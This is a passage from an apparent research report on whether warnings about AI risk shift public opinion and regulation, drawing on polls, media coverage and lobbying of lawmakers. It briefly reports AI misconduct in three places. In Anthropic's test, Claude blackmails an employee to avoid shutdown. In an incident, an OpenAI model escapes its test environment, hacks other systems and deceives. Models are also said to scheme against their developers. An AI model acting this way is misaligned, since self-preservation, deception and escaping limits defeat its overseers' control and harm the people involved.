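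Exaggeration is another danger. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) pooled survey experiments on more than 1,000 political videos and found that populist videos about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. One sample script included the claim that AI was projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), a critique from a technology-policy think tank, objected that this figure has no credible basis in economic research. Because the experiments measured support for a party, they do not show whether the videos made anyone want AI regulation.

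Toscano and Stone (2026) tested views on regulation more directly in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, with an experiment in a survey of almost 6,200 Americans. They told each respondent about a candidate who was randomly assigned a party, Democratic or Republican, and one of three positions on AI. Both Trump and Harris voters tended to favour candidates who would make AI companies liable for harming children. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about candidates who would limit state regulation of AI. Toscano and Stone work with the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against such limits. They advise caution about respondents' claims that they would switch their vote.

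### Who gives the warning

The public, like lawmakers, may believe a company's warning because it seems to go against the company's interest, or discount it because the company has something to gain. The company may gain favourable rules, and it may also gain publicity, since a dangerous product sounds powerful.

How much a company's warning should persuade people depends on how often the company would give it if there were no danger. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is real, and that the company would warn about a real danger 80% of the time. If the company would warn about an imaginary danger only 20% of the time, hearing the warning should raise the listener's estimate from 20% to 50%. If it would do so 64% of the time, because warnings are good for business, the estimate should rise only to about 24%. Two reasonable people can therefore draw different conclusions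 from the same executive's warning if they disagree about how often the company would warn about an imaginary danger.

American conservatives seem suspicious of AI executives' warnings about AI. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripts about AI. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

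For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. This was much more persuasive, although most participants had not heard of the incident. But Engagious did not assign the scripts at random, and it changed other things between rounds. For example, the second script acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction. The comparison therefore suggests that a concrete event is more persuasive than an executive's authority, but it does not isolate the effect of either.

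Participants in the first round supported six proposed safety measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that is true more widely, campaigners may not need to convince people that AI could cause extinction to win support for rules.

Americans are also suspicious when leaders reassure them. In a Blue Rose Research poll of 2,716 people in March 2026, 67% distrusted government and technology leaders who say that AI will not cause widespread job losses, and 26% trusted them. This fits the idea that people discount claims that serve the speaker's interests, but it does not show that people believe the same leaders when those leaders admit to a danger.

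Openness may still improve a company's reputation. In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho used a vignette experiment, in which people judge short descriptions of companies whose features vary. As the title indicates, openness increased trust. But people who trust a company that warns of a danger might believe the danger is serious, or they might feel confident that the company has it under control and see less need for regulation.

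Academics also face difficulties as messengers. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* reports that Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys between 2023 and 2025 found that Americans trust AI scientists less than climate scientists or scientists in general. The main reason was concern that AI research has dangerous unintended consequences. People who distrust AI scientists for this reason may already agree with their warnings.

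Toscano and Stone showed respondents quotations from public figures without naming the speakers. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV's call for the builders of AI to cultivate "moral discernment," 44% with Senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against working people, and 38% with a statement by Altman about scientific progress. Because the speakers were unnamed, these figures compare what they said and do not show whether a pope is more persuasive than a senator or an executive. To test that, researchers would have to show people the same words under different names.

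*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read passages by writers including the academic Stuart Russell and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. Because the author and the argument changed together, differences in reactions can't be attributed to the author alone.

Zhang (2026) has the most direct design, described in the dataset for *Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each spent 40 seconds looking at a mock social media post about an AI risk, randomly attributed to one of six sources, including AI companies, scientists and governments. Zhang measured credibility, fear and trust, but not support for regulation, and released the data without reporting results.

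None of these studies reports whether a warning affects support for regulation differently when it comes from a company than when it comes from someone else, though other studies may. The focus groups provide some support for the suspicious account among American conservatives, but the evidence is too limited to choose between the accounts for everyone else.

### How long the effects last

Survey experiments usually measure opinions within minutes of the message, when the subject is fresh in people's minds and nobody has offered a counterargument. Participants also read the message because the survey requires it, whereas many would ignore it in ordinary life. These conditions can make an effect look larger than it would be in a real campaign.

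To measure how quickly an effect fades, researchers need to question both groups again weeks later and see how much of the original difference remains. Hoes and Gilardi recruited new people for each of their three studies, so earlier headlines could not influence later answers, but they did not track anyone over time. In their first study, AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm rose by 0.28 points. If that effect halved every week, less than 0.02 points would remain after four weeks. If it halved every eight weeks, about 0.20 would remain. Both rates are assumptions, and a single survey is not enough to choose between them.

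Public interest can fade quickly. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, and that the Bletchley Park summit that November had little effect on search volume. But searches measure attention, and people may stay worried after they stop searching.

The effects of a chatbot may outlast those of a headline, because a chatbot can answer each person's objections. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe chatbots' effects on voters as durable. In one experiment they cite, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

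Even a lasting change of opinion may not lead people to make sacrifices. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* tested ten well-known messages about climate change on 13,544 Americans. Most of the messages raised concern, support for policies and similar measures by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none reliably increased donations of real money. If warnings about AI work the same way, the petition in the Social Change Lab trial is a better guide to what people will do than a rating scale, though signing a petition takes much less commitment than giving money or changing a vote.

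## Television, film and online video

People who warn about AI risk can reach an existing audience through television, but they give up some control because a producer or director decides which parts of an interview to use. Some researchers avoid this by making their own videos, and in 2026 OpenAI bought a talk show.

### Interviews on 60 Minutes

Dario Amodei appeared on *60 Minutes*, CBS's weekly news magazine, on 16 November 2025. He said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push up unemployment within five years, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* that he also called for heavier regulation.

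Anthropic's staff described a test in which they gave Claude, the company's AI model, control of an email account at a fictional firm. Claude found messages about a plan to shut it down and about an affair involving the only employee who could prevent the shutdown. It threatened to expose the affair unless the employee cancelled it. Anthropic said that almost all the popular models it tested from other companies also resorted to blackmail, and that Claude stopped doing so after the company made changes.

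The programme drew 11.03 million viewers that night, according to The TV Ratings Guide (2025), compared with the season average of 9.1 million given in CBS News' *About Us*. Football accounts for much of the difference. CBS had just shown an NFL game to 34.29 million people, and the programme's rating among adults under 50 nearly tripled from the previous broadcast. This may help outreach, since many people who leave the television on after a game would never look for news about AI, but they may also pay less attention. The 11.03 million figure covers the whole programme, so fewer people may have watched Amodei.

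CBS, not the interviewee, decides which parts of a *60 Minutes* interview to broadcast. Two weeks before the Amodei interview, the programme aired 28 minutes of a 73-minute interview with President Trump, Fortune (2025) reported. CBS also asked Amodei about the accusation that he exaggerates the risks to help Anthropic's reputation and business. He replied that people can already verify some of the company's claims, while others depend on the future, and "we're not always gonna be right". It is unclear from CBS's account whether the network or the company proposed the interview. If Anthropic did, that would slightly strengthen the accusation, though a sincere company would also want the airtime.

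Geoffrey Hinton is harder to accuse of promoting a product because he left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. That October, he told *60 Minutes* that AI systems might one day take control from people. In September 2026, Bernie Sanders invited Hinton and other experts to brief senators in private, according to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026). The interview may have helped make Hinton known to politicians, but so did his Turing Award and Nobel Prize.

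Amodei's interview has no documented link to a bill or hearing. He was still asking for government regulation seven months later, in ABC News' *Anthropic's CEO raises concerns over rapidly developing AI technology* (2026).

### A documentary in cinemas

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. The filmmakers sought out the speakers. The producer Ted Tremper sent more than 80 emails to people in the industry in spring 2023 and got six replies, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Those six helped the team reach others. The team held preliminary interviews with about 140 people and filmed more than 40, according to Sundance Institute's *"The AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*.

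Most of the company heads refused at first. Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis eventually took part, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not. Elon Musk agreed but "ghosted us at the last minute", the co-director Daniel Roher said in Toronto Life's *Sam Altman is extraordinarily good at acting human*. These refusals suggest that AI executives don't take every chance to talk about danger. They may prefer settings where they know what to expect.

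The speakers disagreed. Eliezer Yudkowsky advised against having children because the future looked so grim, while the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis expected AI to give people extraordinary powers, according to Fortune (2026). The directors had about 3,300 pages of interview transcripts to choose from, so they had far more influence over the film's message than any one speaker did.

*The AI Doc* took $1,271,825 in two weeks at 786 cinemas, according to The Numbers. If a ticket cost $12, about 106,000 people saw the 104-minute film, for a total of about 11 million viewing minutes. If Amodei's interview lasted 12 minutes and all 11.03 million viewers saw it, the total was about 132 million minutes, or twelve times as much. The ticket price and the length of the interview are assumptions, but reasonable changes to them would not close the gap.

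Streaming could change this comparison. The film was on Netflix by mid-September 2026, and "hundreds of millions of people" could now see it, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026). But that figure counts everyone with access, and most subscribers never watch most of what a service offers.

Campaign groups tried to turn the film's viewers into supporters. The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit whose co-founders appear in the film, offered a discussion guide, a list of policies and a movement to join on its web page *The AI Doc*. The Alliance for Secure AI's *Screening of THE AI DOC* advertised an opening-night showing in Washington, after which viewers could question campaigners. In *The One Movie You Have to See to Understand the Promise*, Siskind and Gormely (2026), two members of a Washington think tank,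 urged congressional staff to watch the film. These efforts do not show that any member of Congress acted because of it.

Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center, hoped the film would be like *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 documentary about climate change. The psychologist Jessica Nolan surveyed people before and after they watched Gore's film, and reported in 2010 that they became more knowledgeable, more concerned and more willing to reduce their emissions. But in a follow-up with students, greater willingness did not necessarily lead to action. Ticket sales and minutes watched measure only exposure to *The AI Doc*. A study like Nolan's could measure its effect by comparing viewers with people who wanted to see the film but had not yet done so.

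### What a minute of online video costs

Researchers and campaigners have more control over online video, because they can write, edit and publish it themselves. Charities and individual donors pay for much of this work. For example, 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, spent about $126,000 on one video for its channel AI in Context, including $75,200 of staff time. Robert Miles, who has explained AI risk on YouTube for about a decade, received about $300,000 over three years from the Long-Term Future Fund.

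Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried in September 2025 to compare such projects. He worked with Austin Chen of Manifund, a site through which donors fund them. They started with the total time that people spent watching, which is the number of views multiplied by the length of each video and the share that the average viewer watches. They then multiplied this total by three weights:

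- **Audience:** 1 for an average person, and more for viewers with greater influence or resources.
- **Fidelity:** how well a minute of the video conveys its message, compared with an average minute of Miles's videos.
- **Message:** from −1 to 1, according to how closely the message matches what the person doing the rating wants people to hear.

Dividing the result by the cost gives quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. Viewers watched about 31.6 million minutes of Miles's videos, assuming they watched a third of each. Abramovitch put the cost at $1 million by applying the grants' rate of $100,000 a year to all ten years, which gives 31.6 minutes per dollar before weighting. He gave Miles's audience a weight of 12, and the other two weights multiplied to 1, so the adjusted figure is about 379.

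The audience weight therefore matters a great deal:

| Audience weight applied to Miles | Where the weight comes from | Adjusted minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Abramovitch's rating of Miles's viewers | about 379 |
| 4 | His rating of viewers of another channel, Rational Animations | about 126 |
| 3 | His rating of a mostly American television audience | about 95 |
| 1 | An average person | about 32 |

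Abramovitch also considered a 30-second Super Bowl advertisement, which would cost $8 million and reach 120 million people. It would buy 7.5 minutes of viewing per dollar before weighting and 22.5 after it. Miles's videos are about four times as cost-effective as the advertisement before weighting and about seventeen times after it, so most of their apparent advantage comes from a judgement about who is watching.

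Abramovitch had reasons for that judgement. When he asked about 50 people to name AI-safety video makers, all of them mentioned Miles first, and three said they worked in the field because of his videos. But another video maker in the ranking objected that Miles may be well known only because he started first. The weight also depends on the goal. A video that persuades a few talented people to change careers could be very valuable to AI research but do little to build public support for a law.

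The same video maker disputed his own score of 18 adjusted minutes per dollar for short videos. He calculated 389, saying that Abramovitch had undercounted his viewing time by a factor of ten and overstated his costs. The video maker counted only the four weeks for which he had a grant, at $2,000 a week, while Abramovitch counted all 13 weeks at the same rate. In the comments on another version of the article, *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”*, Abramovitch argued that people could otherwise look more efficient by not paying themselves. That is a good reason to use the higher cost, but it does not settle the disagreement about viewing time, which affects the result more.

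Other inputs were also unreliable. Abramovitch estimated that Rational Animations had spent about $3.5 million, but the channel later told him it had spent $4.4 million. The assumption that people watch a third of each video seems too generous for podcasts, since the same video maker reported that viewers watched an average of 12% of his most-viewed ones. Abramovitch published his spreadsheet and invited readers to insert their own weights, which makes the estimates easier to correct.

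Chen acknowledged that Manifund had funded popular video projects and might support more, so it had an interest in the answer. Mox, a venue where Chen had considered running a programme for video makers, later advertised a paid three-month fellowship for twenty of them, citing a figure of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar. The figure is an average for existing channels, some of which took years to build an audience. A new video maker might do much worse, at least at first.

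### OpenAI's purchase of a talk show

On 2 April 2026 OpenAI announced that it had bought the Technology Business Programming Network (TBPN), a live talk show about technology and business that runs for three hours every weekday. It was OpenAI's first purchase of a media company, and OpenAI did not disclose the price, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI buys TBPN, Silicon Valley’s favourite tech talk show* (2026). The show was probably more valuable to OpenAI for who watched it than for the size of its audience. It had only 58,000 subscribers on YouTube, but its guests included the heads of Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as Net Influencer reported.

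OpenAI (2026) promised that TBPN would go on choosing its own guests and making its own editorial decisions. Altman wrote that he didn't expect the hosts to "go any easier on us", according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026). However, the show now reports to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and the company wants the team to help with its communications and marketing. OpenAI also planned to wind down the show's advertising business, which would leave the hosts financially dependent on a company they cover. That dependence can influence a programme even if the owner never vetoes a guest.

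A commentary in Fortune (2026) called the conflict of interest a valid concern but considered it less important than OpenAI moving closer to where people form their opinions. OpenAI could use this position to warn people about AI or to reassure them. It described the purchase as a way to support "a real, constructive conversation" about the changes AI brings, and did not mention catastrophic risk. Researchers could test whether ownership affects the show by comparing its guests and its treatment of OpenAI and competitors before and after April 2026.

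According to Punchbowl News' *AI giants face Dem backlash*, AI companies were spending tens of millions of dollars to persuade people that their products are safe and beneficial, but had made little impression on leading Democrats.

### Whom journalists quote

A company can also influence coverage without buying an outlet if reporters rely on it for information. *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), by Brennen, Howard and Nielsen of the Reuters Institute in Oxford, examined 760 articles about AI from six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles centred on the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the people and organisations quoted came from industry, about twice the share from universities and six times the share from government. The study covers AI in general and predates ChatGPT, so the shares may differ in recent reporting on AI risk.

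In its written account of the Amodei interview, CBS quotes three people by name, all of whom work for Anthropic. It identifies critics only as "some in Silicon Valley". CBS states that Claude "has no thoughts or feelings", then reports that Anthropic's researchers identified patterns of activity inside the model as "panic", without asking an outside scientist whether that interpretation was reasonable.

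In the journalists' defence, CBS attributed the claims to Anthropic, put the main criticism to Amodei and pointed out that the company's warnings had not stopped it from gaining customers. Anthropic also ran the tests, so a reporter who wanted a first-hand description had to speak to its staff, but could also ask an independent expert what the results mean.

*The AI Doc* also featured many other people, including the industry critics Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender. Even so, a review summarised in Briefly's *A New AI Documentary Puts CEOs in the Hot Seat* found the film too easy on the executives and said their answers often lacked depth. Roher also told Toronto Life that Altman's views on how companies are releasing the technology were "insufficient", though he called Altman "a genius communicator".

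## Opinion polls of the public and of officials

Polls can show what people believed after a warning, while audience figures only show how many people it could have reached. Pollsters had an unusual chance to ask in September 2026, when an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Dario Amodei then called on the top US companies to slow AI development together, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the call, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). Several pollsters questioned Americans about AI in the next two weeks.

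### Fear of AI and support for slowing it

Public First, a London firm, interviewed 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, asking how great the risk was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% answered "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% moderate. Landymore reported that another 22% saw a very small risk or none. Newspapers added up the first three answers, which total 63%, and wrote that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk. Only 37% chose "almost certain" or "significant".

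Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The question measures worry rather than probability, so a person who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably answer "very concerned". More people feared misuse than loss of control. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

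Most Americans wanted AI development to slow down, but the size of the majority depended on the answers on offer:

| Poll | Dates in September 2026 | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 | AI is "good enough", so pause: 48%. Continue, for the benefits: 31% |
| Ipsos for Reuters | 17–20 | Slowing down would be good: 55%. Bad: 13% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 | AI is developing too quickly: 64%. Too slowly: 8% |
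| Quinnipiac University | Published on 30 | Stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated: 30%. Slow down: 47% |

A campaigner could accurately quote either 48% or 77% as the share who want a slower pace. Quinnipiac's question is the most informative of the four because it separates a halt from a slowdown. The slowdown was more popular. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found, in its own poll, that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. This suggests that a law like the Sanders–Casar bill, which would ban superintelligence permanently, has less public support than the headline figures imply.

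Safety rules were even more popular. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. This question is a better test of support than the one about "guardrails", which 91% considered important, because it mentions a downside. But that downside falls mainly on companies, and nobody asked respondents whether they would accept higher prices or a Chinese lead in exchange for the same standards.

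Pollsters have asked about safety and competition in general terms. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reported that 81% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll ranked safety above staying at the forefront of innovation, while 14% did the reverse. The split was narrower, at 73% to 23%, when Reuters and Ipsos described the alternative as keeping a lead over other countries.

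### How much opinion had changed

A single poll taken after a warning gives little evidence of whether opinion changed. The best comparison is with an earlier poll in which the same organisation asked the same question. Quinnipiac had asked about AI in April 2025 and again in March 2026, when it published another release titled *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ipsos had asked one of its questions regularly since March 2026.

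| Question | Earlier poll | Later poll | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University) | 44%, April 2025 | 55%, March 2026 | +11 |
| The same question (Quinnipiac University) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 | −2 |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs (Quinnipiac University) | 56%, April 2025 | 70%, March 2026 | +14 |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI (Quinnipiac University) | 69%, April 2025 | 74%, March 2026 | +5 |
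| AI is having a negative impact on society (Ipsos for Reuters) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 | +3 |

The headline of Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) is based on the result in the last row. The poll of 1,277 adults had a margin of error of 3 percentage points, so if Ipsos repeated it many times, about 95% of the results would fall within 3 points of the true figure. A change between two polls is less certain than either result because both contain error. Its margin is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. If the August poll also had a margin of 3 points, that is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points.

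The true change from August to September could therefore be anywhere from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7. Anxiety may well have reached a new high, but these two polls can't confirm it, because only a change of more than about 4 points would be distinguishable from chance.

Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the other waves had similar margins, a change between two waves would have to exceed about 4.7 points to be distinguished from chance. The 11-point rise in pessimism about AI in daily life between April 2025 and March 2026 is well above that threshold, but the small fall by September could be chance. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI*, based on surveys with Bentley University, also reports that more Americans than in past years thought AI did more harm than good and expected it to reduce jobs.

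Published margins of error are not always comparable. Quinnipiac's allows for weighting, the adjustment pollsters make when a sample has, for example, too few young people. Weighting makes a poll more representative but less precise. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 people in March, but its margin is the same as for a simple random sample of about 880. Public First's margin of 2.2 points is almost exactly what its sample of 2,064 people would give without allowing for weighting, so its poll was probably less precise than the margin suggests. Margins of error also don't account for badly worded questions or samples that leave out certain kinds of people.

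Comparing results from different pollsters is even harder. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the 64% figure from a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found 63% in February, which suggests that opinion has not moved, but 16% of Pew's respondents chose "not sure", and the share among those who gave an opinion was 75%. YouGov (2026) reports that 71% said AI was moving too fast in a poll of 9–11 May. These polls show no sign of a rise after the September warnings.

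Voters already preferred caution in December 2025, too, when eight in ten in a Fox News poll favoured careful development of AI and two in ten favoured rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. However, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18–21 September, is some evidence that opinion has changed. The warnings may also have changed beliefs about extinction without changing views of AI in daily life. Quinnipiac reported no result on human survival in March, so its 73% cannot be compared with an earlier figure.

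Opinion on AI may have become more divided by party. In YouGov's poll of 29 May to 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. AP-NORC's figures in late September were 76% and 54%. That 22-point gap is far too large to be chance, given margins of error of 4.3 and 4.7 points for the two groups (AP-NORC, 2026). It is less certain that the gap grew, because the two pollsters asked different questions. If it did grow, one possible cause is that President Trump publicly rejected a slowdown, which gave Republicans a reason to see the subject as partisan. Even so, similar shares of both parties told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government.

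### Other explanations for the worry

Even a clear rise after the warnings would not show that the warnings caused it. The Hugging Face breach, for example, had happened that summer, so somebody who became frightened of AI in September might have been reacting to the breach, to Amodei's essay or to both. Their effects are also hard to separate in principle, because the breach made the essay more believable.

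Quinnipiac's March results show that fear for jobs had grown well before then. CBS News (2026) surveyed 2,064 adults that May and found that a majority expected AI to take away American jobs, as a majority had throughout the past year.

Data centres also angered people. In March, Americans opposed building one in their own community by 65% to 24%, and most opponents mentioned electricity costs and water use. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026), a report from the polling group Navigator Research, found that local opposition had jumped between December and September. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported that concern about AI's environmental impact had grown over the year. Candidates in the November midterm elections took up the subject, so many voters heard politicians criticise AI without discussing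 extinction.

The warnings may have worked even though worry did not clearly rise, because worry might otherwise have fallen as people got used to the technology. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed news of AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. People tend to overstate how closely they follow the news, but this is still strong evidence that the warnings reached them.

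Pollsters could narrow down the cause of a rise in concern by interviewing a new random sample every day. Slowly rising electricity bills could not explain a sudden jump the day after Amodei's essay, though other news from that week could. Interviewing the same people several times would also show who changed their mind and what they had heard in the meantime. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked the same questions about AI in February–March and June–July, which provides a baseline from before the warnings.

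Only random assignment would separate the effect of the warnings from the effects of other events. Researchers could recruit a large panel, pay a randomly chosen half to read or watch the warnings as they appear, and survey everyone a month later. Both halves would experience the same breach, data-centre disputes and election campaign.

Famous warnings are hard to study this way, however, because most of the comparison group hears them anyway. Suppose 69% of the unpaid half followed the news, compared with 80% of the paid half. If following the news made people 9 percentage points more likely to be concerned, the share who were concerned would differ between the halves by only 0.11 × 9, or about 1 point. Measuring that difference to within 1 point would require about 19,000 people in each half, making each some 15 times the size of the whole Reuters/Ipsos sample. A documentary or interview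 that few people would otherwise watch would be much easier to test.

### Concern and voting priority

People who worry about AI can still base their votes on other issues, such as food prices. Navigator found that 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority, more than double the share in December but far below the shares that named the cost of living or jobs.

In the same month, 71% of respondents to Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) said they preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. The two results are compatible because Quinnipiac's question was only about AI, not the other issues a voter might care about. In an actual election, the candidate with the stricter AI policy may also have a tax policy the voter dislikes. Even if everyone in Navigator's 16% wanted stricter rules, they would amount to less than a quarter of Quinnipiac's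 71%.

Some survey questions blur this distinction. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults told AP-NORC it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, and about half said so about promoting innovation. These answers show how people rank goals within AI policy, but not how they rank AI among the government's other responsibilities.

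Lawmakers risk little by either adopting or ignoring a popular position that few people vote on. Companies that oppose a bill may care about it far more than the average voter who supports it. But the 16% of voters who consider the issue a priority are enough to matter in a close race if they vote on it, and politicians have reason to expect more of them because their share has doubled since December.

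### Trust in companies, parties and government

About half of the people in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. People can think executives are sincere without agreeing with them or trusting them to handle the problem, so Landymore went too far in concluding that "the public is buying what AI leaders are saying". In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Reuters and Ipsos found that 73% thought the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm.

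Quinnipiac's results on safety standards fit the idea that distrust of companies increases support for regulation, but Americans don't have much confidence in the people who would write the rules. When AP-NORC asked which party they trusted more to handle AI, 23% of respondents chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither, while nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better on AI. Quinnipiac's analyst, Tim Malloy, nevertheless described independent voters as siding with Democrats on AI. The two results could both be right, because people who trust neither party may still lean towards one when pressed to choose.

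President Trump's ratings on AI show how much poll results depend on the answers offered. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters, 19% approved of his handling of AI and 29% said they were not sure. In an AP-NORC poll taken within two weeks of that survey, 31% approved and almost everyone took a side. Among people who gave an opinion, approval was about 27% in *Trump and AI* and 32% in the AP-NORC poll, so most of the difference disappears.

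Voters also disagree about who should oversee AI. In the Fox News poll of December 2025, 28% wanted the technology industry to do it, 26% preferred state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* reports another poll in which most people lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to "properly regulate AI technology". A campaign with large majority support for "rules for AI" can therefore lose much of that support once a bill names the regulator.

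### What officials think

Surveys of officials are rarer than polls of the public. Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local US policymakers in 2022 and 2023 for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025). A majority supported government oversight of AI. Democrats supported it more consistently, but Republican support rose to a majority between 2022 and 2023. The officials expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, and many felt they knew too little to make decisions about it.

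OpenAI released ChatGPT between the waves, and the pause letter and the extinction statement followed in 2023. As with changes in public opinion, it is therefore unclear whether Republican officials shifted in response to the warnings, to ChatGPT or to their voters' changing views. Local officials also have little power over frontier developers. They are more likely to decide whether a data centre gets a building permit or whether the police may use facial recognition, and their views on those questions may not carry over to a federal law on superintelligence.

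National legislators are harder to survey because there are so few of them. If 100 of the 535 voting members of Congress answered a questionnaire, the margin of error would be nearly 9 points even if they were a random sample, and a change between two such surveys would have to exceed about 12 points to be distinguishable from sampling error. Members who already care about AI would be more likely to reply, and some would leave the answers to their staff. Legislators also have reasons to hide their opinions from pollsters, or to express opinions they never act on. Bills, votes and questions at hearings are usually better evidence of where a legislator stands, though they reveal less about the reasons.

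## Briefings and hearings for lawmakers

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has provided the most detailed public record of a campaign to brief lawmakers on AI risk. Its staff have published their methods and counted their supporters, and some of the lawmakers they met later spoke in Parliament. Readers can therefore follow the campaign from the first email to a bill, although most of the numbers come from ControlAI itself.

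### How ControlAI briefs a lawmaker

García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with UK parliamentarians, first looked for members interested in AI. This was slow, so ControlAI also emailed members who had shown no interest in it, and more of them agreed to meet than García Martínez expected. ControlAI sent reminders to those who did not reply. At the end of a meeting, García Martínez tried to ask which other colleague might be interested.

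Many lawmakers have nobody else to ask about AI. A member of the House of Commons typically has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none. García Martínez estimated that 80–85% of the parliamentarians in the early meetings knew little about AI beyond occasionally using a chatbot. They welcomed the chance to ask "silly questions" in private.

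A briefing lasts about 45 minutes, and two ControlAI staff usually attend. García Martínez opens with the one-sentence 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI and lets the lawmaker read the list of signatories. Showing that Geoffrey Hinton and Sam Altman signed it lets a campaigner explain why AI could wipe out humanity without first having to prove that it could. Some lawmakers reply that executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment. García Martínez then points to Hinton, who had left Google, and to employees who were willing to give up shares worth millions.

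The explanation relies on phrases that a lawmaker can repeat. One is that AI is "grown, not built", meaning that engineers train a system on data instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and can't fully explain the result. García Martínez also describes experiments in which models schemed against their developers, and compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which must pass safety checks before public use. Press cuttings and a YouGov poll that ControlAI helped to produce are meant to show that voters care. In the poll, 87% of Britons supported making developers prove that their systems are safe before release.

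ControlAI then asks the lawmaker to sign a short statement, which García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* quotes in full. The statement says that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority, and that specialised AI brings benefits but superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". Signatories ask the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems.

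Staff and MPs who saw a draft of the statement predicted that no lawmaker would sign anything containing the word "extinction". More than 100 have signed, which is an achievement, but the wording makes signing easier. Signatories say only that experts have warned of extinction, not that they expect it themselves. They also ask the government for something it had already promised, and the statement does not mention a pause or a ban.

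After one lawmaker interrupted a briefing to ask "Alright, but what can I do about it?", García Martínez began suggesting earlier in the conversation what a supporter could do, such as speak in a debate, question a minister or introduce ControlAI to a colleague. As more lawmakers signed, ControlAI began arguing to them that superintelligence should be prohibited.

### How support grew

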